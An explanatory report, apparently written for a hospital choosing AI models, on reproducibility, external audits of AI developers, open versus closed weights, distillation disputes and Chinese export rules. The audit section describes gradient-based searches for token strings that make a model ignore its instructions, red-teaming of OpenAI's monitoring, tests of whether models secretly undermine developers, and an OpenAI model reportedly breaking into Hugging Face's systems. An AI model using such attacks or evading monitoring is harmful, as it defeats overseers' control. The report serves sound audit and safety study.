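Identical model files can still produce different text. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice gets 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A new graphics card or software version may change the order. The differences are tiny, but when "paused" and "stopped" have almost the same score, they can change which one ranks higher, and that choice affects every later token.

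The number of requests that a server handles at once can have the same effect. In 2025, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests didn't affect the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly. A hospital that must be able to reproduce a letter exactly could accept the lower speed, since its graphics card is idle most of the day.

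For most purposes, the hospital only needs to know that the letters haven't become worse. It can save a complete copy of the software along with the weights, note the type of card, and rerun its 300 test stays after every update. If it rents the model from a host, it controls none of this, and its own checksum doesn't show which file the host is using.

Freezing everything is risky because old software accumulates security holes, and a model from 2026 will lack information about a blood thinner approved in 2028 or a later guideline that changes when to restart warfarin. The hospital could update the version in daily use and keep each old version, with its software, on a machine without a network connection. Ten years of annual versions, at 54 gigabytes each, would fit on one ordinary disk.

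## Relying on outside auditors for what users cannot see

Even if the hospital keeps every version of an open-weight model on its own disks, it can't see which internal tests the model failed or what its developer noticed during training. Customers of closed services see even less. Outside auditors sometimes get to examine this material and publish their conclusions. The weight those conclusions deserve depends largely on what the auditors could examine.

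### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers |
| Partial access | Also read token probabilities or raw reasoning traces, or test a version without its safeguards |
| Weights | Also read activations, calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures, and fine-tune the model |
| Staff and documents | Read training records and internal test results, and question the people who built the model |

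An auditor who can only send queries has roughly the same access as the hospital has through an API. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this access, because queries produce evidence of what a model does, while a developer's documents only describe it. Queries are also easy to repeat, and they work on any kind of model.

For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

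### The case against relying on queries

Suppose an auditor sends a closed model the notes from 3,000 invented hospital stays and finds no dangerous error in the letters it writes. The true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 36 dangerous letters a year at this hospital. This estimate assumes that the invented stays resemble real ones.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model learn too little to predict how it will behave in new situations. These auditors also can't test the parts of a service, such as the model and its filter, separately. If the service blocks a question about a poison, they can't tell whether the model itself would have refused, so they don't know what would happen if the filter missed a similar question.

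Auditors can find failures much faster with access to the weights. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a string of 20 tokens in a referral letter could make the model ignore its instructions. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one token of the string. An auditor who can only query the model has to try these changes one at a time. With the weights, the auditor can calculate gradients to estimate the effects of all 2 million changes in one forward and backward pass, then try only the most promising ones. A short round of fine-tuning can also show whether the model still has dangerous knowledge that its safety training only taught it not to reveal.

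Documents help auditors choose what to test. An auditor who saw that a model had been tuned only on finished letters, like the hospital's own, would know to test how it handles a missing order.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that auditors who test only the finished model start too late. Its example is the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2026 one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which no customer could have tested this way, and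 found several new weaknesses.

The hospital mainly wants to know how often the letters contain errors. An auditor can measure this fairly directly by querying the model, if the auditor uses the same version, instructions and safeguards as the hospital. Deeper access matters more for studying rare failures, hidden behaviour and anything that happened before release.

### Security and secrecy

Developers reply that every outsider with deep access is another possible source of leaks, and that stolen weights can't be taken back. METR itself disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, such as how much computation they use for training.

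Casper and colleagues suggest reducing these risks by letting auditors run their own programs on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, under contracts that forbid disclosure.

Developers have used contracts to control publication as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some GPT-5 testers versions without safeguards and letting others read raw reasoning traces. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. A sample contract treated all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed the reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but readers couldn't know whether it would have approved a damaging one. Protecting weights doesn't justify giving a developer that much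 control over an auditor's conclusions.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let auditors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

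Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

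OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, set up four narrower projects.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and staff |
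| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards) | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, and selected internal tests |

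NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this, stating that its assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. They can ask for more access during their six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

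Neither Transluce nor METR takes payment for this kind of work from the company it assesses, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and Anthropic gave METR free tokens. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse fees. It still depends on developers for access, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

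Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The four assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it can publish something an employee said, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to give the statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive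 its full report.

If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception are weak, a hospital that uses GPT-6.2 Astra should put less trust in a model's statement that it has compared two drug lists. But Transluce's six weeks of work don't start until early December, so its report won't appear before 2027. And none of the four projects measures how accurately a model summarises medical notes.

### What METR found at Anthropic

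METR has published a large audit of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, carried out between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The test scores included those of unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

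Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence included an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but with substantial uncertainty.

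The interviews and internal messages helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

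METR's access also allowed it to compare what Anthropic wrote privately and publicly. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2, which no customer could have discovered from outside.

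The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

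METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even if the categories for redaction are narrow, readers of this audit can't check most of the important evidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify but calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for keeping the material from competitors do not justify withholding it from a committee that can read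 it in private. His argument is persuasive because Anthropic had already let six outsiders see such material under confidentiality rules.

More openness wouldn't settle every dispute. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of "verifying" safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants have agreed rules for checking a company's books, but METR had to devise much of its method as it went, and its staff did not all agree on the answer.

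### Audits of open-weight models

Anyone can audit an open-weight model without asking the developer and publish the results unredacted. The hospital could hire a university group to examine Kimi K3.1 Pro with full access to the weights. But internal records stay closed unless the developer shares them. The four claims that Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI show how much an outsider could check with published weights alone.

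| Claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward the model for undermining its developer's controls | No, this needs training records |
| Demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour | Yes |
| The model hasn't tried it during the developer's internal use | No, this needs usage records |
| Its reasoning would give it away | Partly, from the raw traces in the outsider's own tests |

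Outsiders may also lack the money or equipment to run the tests that published weights allow. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. It considered this too demanding for most outside groups to repeat, so it asked them to review its methods instead. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the procedure. OpenAI reported which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review was useful, but it mostly checked experiments that OpenAI had run itself.

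Nobody has to audit a model because its weights are public. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but none of the four Chinese developers that lead in open weights. Government institutes have tested some Chinese models. Other audits depend on whether researchers find a model interesting and can get a grant, so a small model that suits a hospital well might attract no auditor.

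### How to read an audit report

Casper and colleagues emphasise that an audit is hard to interpret unless the auditors disclose their access and methods. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. For other reports, the hospital can look for answers to the table's questions itself. The last column applies these questions to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

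| Question | What to watch for | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What did the auditors want to find out? | A good result on one risk tells the hospital little about errors in letters | How fast Anthropic's research was moving |
| Which version did they examine? | Results may not apply to the next version, or to the same one with different safeguards | Several models, some unreleased; the work ended before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 |
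| What access did they have? | Queries alone can miss rare or hidden failures, while documents alone don't show how a model behaves | Internal records and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models |
| Who paid, and who controlled access? | Auditors may want another contract or another invitation | No fee; Anthropic supplied tokens and could decline requests |
| What did the developer withhold? | Readers can't check conclusions that rest on redacted evidence | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

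## Why developers release or withhold weights

Moonshot AI paid to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and then let anyone download its weights. Anthropic keeps its weights private and works hard to stop others from copying its models' capabilities. Both policies follow fairly directly from how the companies earn money, so they can change when the business changes. A hospital that expects to need a successor to the model it chooses today therefore can't assume the successor will be available on the same terms.

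### What a developer gains by giving a model away

NVIDIA has the simplest reason to publish models. It sells most of the graphics cards that run them, and a hospital that runs a model in its own building needs at least one card. NVIDIA gains even when someone else trained the model. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, it used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had compressed, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). NVIDIA designed that version's 4-bit format for its own cards.

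Webster points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can use their own hardware to run the model for users. Publication also brings attention, and DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how much attention helps in attracting investors and staff.

Attention doesn't pay for training, however. Under an MIT licence, a host that spent nothing on training can undercut the developer's own service, which is why Moonshot now wants a share of large hosts' revenue. Moonshot reportedly asked for 30%, which would give it 54 cents of the $1.80 a day that a host would charge to process the hospital's notes, without having to run the hardware itself.

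Alibaba has stopped releasing the weights of its best models. It published Qwen weights freely from 2023, and *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded them more than a billion times and built 113,000 variations. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran Qwen locally would need its cloud for heavier work. But customers who can download the best model have less reason to pay Alibaba to run it. From September 2025, Alibaba offered its flagships, including the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model, only through its API, and promised open models only in "developer-friendly sizes".

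With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba again published the weights of its largest model, this time under a licence that lets it charge large hosting companies. This removes much of the conflict between publishing weights and earning money from the model, since Alibaba can earn something when a customer rents it elsewhere. Alibaba's own service still has an advantage because it accepts images and the downloadable version doesn't.

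Meta has moved from publishing its models' weights toward withholding them. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could publish its Llama models without hurting its business because it didn't rely on selling access to them. That reason no longer applies once a company treats its best model as a product. In April 2026, Meta introduced a closed flagship, Muse Spark, and it has since published only the much smaller Muse Glimmer from that family.

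OpenAI and Google publish small models alongside their closed flagship models. A free model with 30 billion weights attracts programmers and takes little business from GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Anthropic publishes no weights. It sells access to Claude, and if it released the weights under a permissive licence, any company with enough GPUs could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it.

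| Developer | What it publishes | What it keeps closed | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Nemotron | Little of importance to this business | Graphics cards |
| Moonshot AI | Its largest models | Little, after a short delay | Its own service and licences for hosts |
| Alibaba | Qwen, including the largest 3.8 model | The best Qwen 3.6 model and some features of 3.8 | Shopping and cloud computing |
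| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Advertising |
| Google | Gemma | Gemini | Advertising and cloud computing |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Its main GPT models | Subscriptions and API access |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Claude | Subscriptions and API access |

A hospital that uses an open model to write its letters therefore can't assume that the next version will be open. The next version is most likely to be open if the model is small, since almost every developer in the table has a reason to publish small models.

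### The distillation dispute

Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect a model, because a rival can train on its answers, a method called distillation. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. The table gives Anthropic's counts.

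| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

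Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers distilling it went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, which produced training material even though Claude's real reasoning trace was hidden. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

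Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has a commercial interest in the accusation. It also has a political one, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argues that much of the progress of Chinese models depends on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the limits have failed.

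Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the fully open Olmo models, replied the same day in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to noticeably affect its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in all. That is far more than the roughly 20 billion tokens of comparable examples used for Olmo 3, and Lambert thought ten times Olmo 3's amount would be reasonable.

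Lambert still wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese models can do after their final training. Adding a stronger model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the computation, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Lambert sees distillation mainly as a way for companies short of chips to buy computation through someone else's API. He expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation.

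Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At Lambert's rate per exchange, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his February estimate. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

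In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) take the opposite view from Lambert, calling distillation the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support, because a company can put great effort into something that helps only moderately. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so this data probably affected only the last stage of training.

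A better argument against Lambert is that the benefits of copying may accumulate. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so a company that copies abilities today also gets better tools for building its next model.

Benchmark scores don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours stronger defences, interprets Epoch AI's index as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to 9 points that November. The agencies say the distillation campaigns were going on during this period, but the gap might have grown even more without them. SCSP also warns that a narrowing gap can't show whether distillation or good engineering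 was responsible.

### Why closed developers show users less

Tests on mathematics problems show how much a distiller can gain from reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared three kinds of training material taken from a stronger model. The table gives the scores of a student model with 1.5 billion weights, after training on each kind, on school mathematics and harder competition problems.

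| What the student trained on | School mathematics | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 74.9% | 44.2% |
| Traces rewritten to spoil them for training | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Final answers only | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The difference was smaller for a student model with 1 billion weights, which solved only 8.2% of the competition problems with full traces and 6.5% with answers alone. Answers alone can also teach a student more in other tasks, because a finished program or discharge letter contains much more to learn from than the number that answers a mathematics problem. Even so, the results help explain why the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the large AI developers, ranks the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent kinds of distillation. Lambert suspects that Google hid Gemini's traces for this reason.

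Anthropic first responded by using software to recognise distillers' prompts, checking identities more strictly, and sharing information with other developers. In September, it introduced preserved thinking, its name for restrictions on returned reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a reduction of the same size in the number of reasoning tokens they extracted. Anthropic can only count the distillers it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. But if the figures are roughly right, closed developers now have good evidence that hiding reasoning hinders distillation, and little reason to show it again. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting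 adversarial distillation* described protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cybersecurity.

Some defences could also affect the answers. The three agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen data less useful. A distiller sends many narrow, repetitive requests. The hospital's requests are also narrow and repetitive, since each contains the same instructions and another patient's notes, but it sends only 100 a day, whereas Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 each at the peak. A careful system should therefore be able to tell them apart. If it made a mistake, the hospital would receive slightly worse letters with no error message, as researchers would have under Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't degrade the service for legitimate customers. A hospital could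 ask its supplier to agree in the contract to refuse suspicious requests openly.

Lambert writes that if developers really considered distillation an extreme risk, they would stop selling API access to their best models and offer them only inside their own products. He doubts that any leading developer will do so soon, because too many customers build on the APIs. If one did, the hospital would lose its own instructions and records as well as the trace.

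### The arguments over release

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against early restrictions on open models. NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic is not on the list. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application builders as well as among model developers. They add that customers want to know "they will not become locked into a single provider". A hospital that tuned GPT-4.1, for example, could lose both the model and the tuning service. Many signatories sell cards, hosting or software for open models, so the letter serves their interests, but its point about customers can still be valid.

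Brookings adds that a local model keeps working when the internet connection or the supplier fails, and that outsiders can build specialised software around it without needing permission. It also argues that closed models' safeguards can harm security, and quotes Hugging Face's complaint that Claude's safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

The main argument for withholding weights is that nobody can take them back once they are released. Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anthropic also applies this argument to distilled models, saying that if someone publishes their weights, abilities copied without Claude's safeguards spread beyond any single government's control.

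The industry letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent reviewers find more flaws, as they do in open-source software. The comparison with software is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers publish a fix, and an attacker gains nothing from keeping the old version. With a model, outside testing helps honest users choose and repair it, but attackers can keep using the old weights for as long as they are useful.

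Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. A simple calculation supports their warning. If 20 powerful models had been released without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe from each release could still be as high as 14%, and later models are more capable than those 20.

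Withholding weights also has limited effect if other developers release equally capable models. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5, but anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is just as good at hacking. Anthropic's restriction gave cyber defenders some months to prepare. That may be valuable, but much less so than keeping the ability out of attackers' hands.

James Landay, a Stanford professor who wants universities to build fully open models, thinks both sides of this dispute settle for too little openness. He told Stanford HAI that releasing weights is just "open distribution", because users can run the model but can't see how its developer made it. If that is all openness means, he says, people have "traded one set of closed labs for another". His standard requires the code, the tools, and either the training data or an account of it detailed enough to audit. He also argues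 that the main advances behind today's models, such as the transformer (the basic design of nearly all language models), came from published research that others could question and build on, so secrecy may slow the next advance.

Landay makes a strong case on trust and science, but releasing data and code doesn't solve the problem of recall, because a developer can't take them back any more than it can take back weights. Publishing the data would let outsiders check whether it contained instructions for making a pathogen, but it would also make any such instructions available to everyone.

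Özcan and colleagues want the evidence about each model to determine how openly it is released. Under their tiered approach, developers could publish weaker models freely but would have to meet stricter conditions for more capable ones. In future, developers might give the weights of the most dangerous models only to verified users for approved purposes. Özcan and colleagues compare this to restricted access to medical databases.

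*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss to argue that developers need a common standard. OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of the model, concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released gpt-oss. The paper calls this comparison a moving target. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the last, the danger after ten releases is 2.6 times its starting level, even though every release passed the test. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation.

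Under tiered release, a hospital might obtain the weights of a strong model that the public couldn't, because it can prove its identity and purpose. But each approved copy adds to the risk of a leak. If 1,000 organisations each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. Tiered release also works only if developers in different countries accept it, and a developer that refuses gains users from those that comply.

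### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Anthropic may have created a useful test of how much distillation helps. If Chinese development depends mainly on distillation, open-weight models should fall further behind once the supply of Claude's reasoning has dropped by 90% or more. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the drop and was only 64 days behind an earlier Claude, but Moonshot could have collected its data before then. Models released in mid-2027 will be better evidence, provided distillers haven't found another source.

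Researchers could also find out whether open models help attackers more than defenders. They would need to record which models criminals used, what those models added to the criminals' skills, and how quickly defenders using the same models fixed the flaws. Both sides of the debate rely heavily on single cases, such as the Hugging Face investigation.

Better data wouldn't settle whether training on a rival's answers is wrong. Lambert says nearly everyone who builds models trains on text from models they don't own, and the industry letter places distillation in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. The letter also objects to unlawful extraction, so OpenAI can sign it and still accuse DeepSeek. Using fake accounts is easier to condemn than the training itself, because it is deceptive. A hospital that bought its drafts honestly and trained a small model on them would have deceived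 nobody, even if it broke its contract.

People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about release. Suppose a model had a one in 1,000 chance of enabling a catastrophe but was certain to save thousands of hospitals money and protect them from a supplier's decisions. Someone who would give up almost any benefit to avoid a catastrophe would keep the weights closed, while someone more worried about a few companies controlling a technology everybody depends on might publish them. The signatories and Brookings also count American leadership as a benefit in itself, whereas Landay says that with full openness it matters less "whose flag is on the release".

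## How rules in China and the United States change what users get

Developers can't always decide who gets a model. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order made two Claude models unavailable to users for 19 days. In October, China proposed requiring licenses to export its most powerful models. Nearly all the leading models come from these two countries, so their rules also affect hospitals in countries that have no say in making them.

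### Public AI services in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers one to the public in mainland China. The provider must keep illegal and politically forbidden content out of the answers. If some gets through, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that builds an application on a model someone else has filed usually completes a simpler registration.

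A technical standard from 2024 turned these duties into tests. The supplier writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must answer at least 90% of a random sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Without the limit on refusing harmless questions, a model could pass by refusing everything that mentions politics.

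The Measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital in Shanghai whose doctors review every draft letter is therefore probably exempt, though health and privacy laws still apply. If the hospital put a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about their letters, it would no longer be exempt. Under the 2024 standard, suppliers were to build public services on filed models, which in practice means Chinese ones.

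These duties don't apply to a hospital in Ohio or Nairobi that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, but China's rules can still affect the weights it receives. Webster points out that the rules cover many stages of development, from training data to the finished online service. A developer that wants to offer the same model in China therefore has a reason to build the required restrictions into the weights, which foreign users also download.

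### What the export draft would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The commerce and science ministries proposed additions to it on 16 October 2026 in Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft lists 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

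The AI entries cover large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as operating other software. The table lists the entries most relevant to users, as described in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) and 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

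| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models above 2 trillion weights | Licence |
| Models trained on China's "important data" and offered as a service | Licence |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Ban |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Licence |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
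| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban |

China's Data Security Law defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, vital parts of the economy, important aspects of people's lives and major public interests. "Important data" is a less sensitive category. The entries for both categories apply to models of any size. For example, a large collection of Chinese patient records might count as important data. A small medical model trained on those records could then need an export licence, although the much larger general model it was built on might not.

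The vulnerability entry could cover general models, because a model that programs well can usually also look for flaws in programs, whether or not its developer meant it to. If officials treated every such model as vulnerability-finding technology, the entry would cover many models with far fewer than 2 trillion weights. The ministry probably doesn't intend such a broad reading, since it describes its proposed scope as precise and limited and says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds.

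### Weights and access

The draft treats a model differently depending on how it reaches a foreign user. According to the commerce ministry's answers reproduced by Wallstreetcn, the treatment depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, application, website or online software | Outside the controls |
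| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on computers abroad | Licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| A version already public | Outside the controls |

A hospital abroad could therefore keep sending notes to Alibaba's API. If the hospital wanted Alibaba to install a restricted closed model in the hospital's own building, so that the notes never left, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence. China's general rules on technology exports give the ministries 30 working days to review an application and another 15 to issue the licence after the parties sign a contract. These periods total nine weeks, and the ministries could refuse the application.

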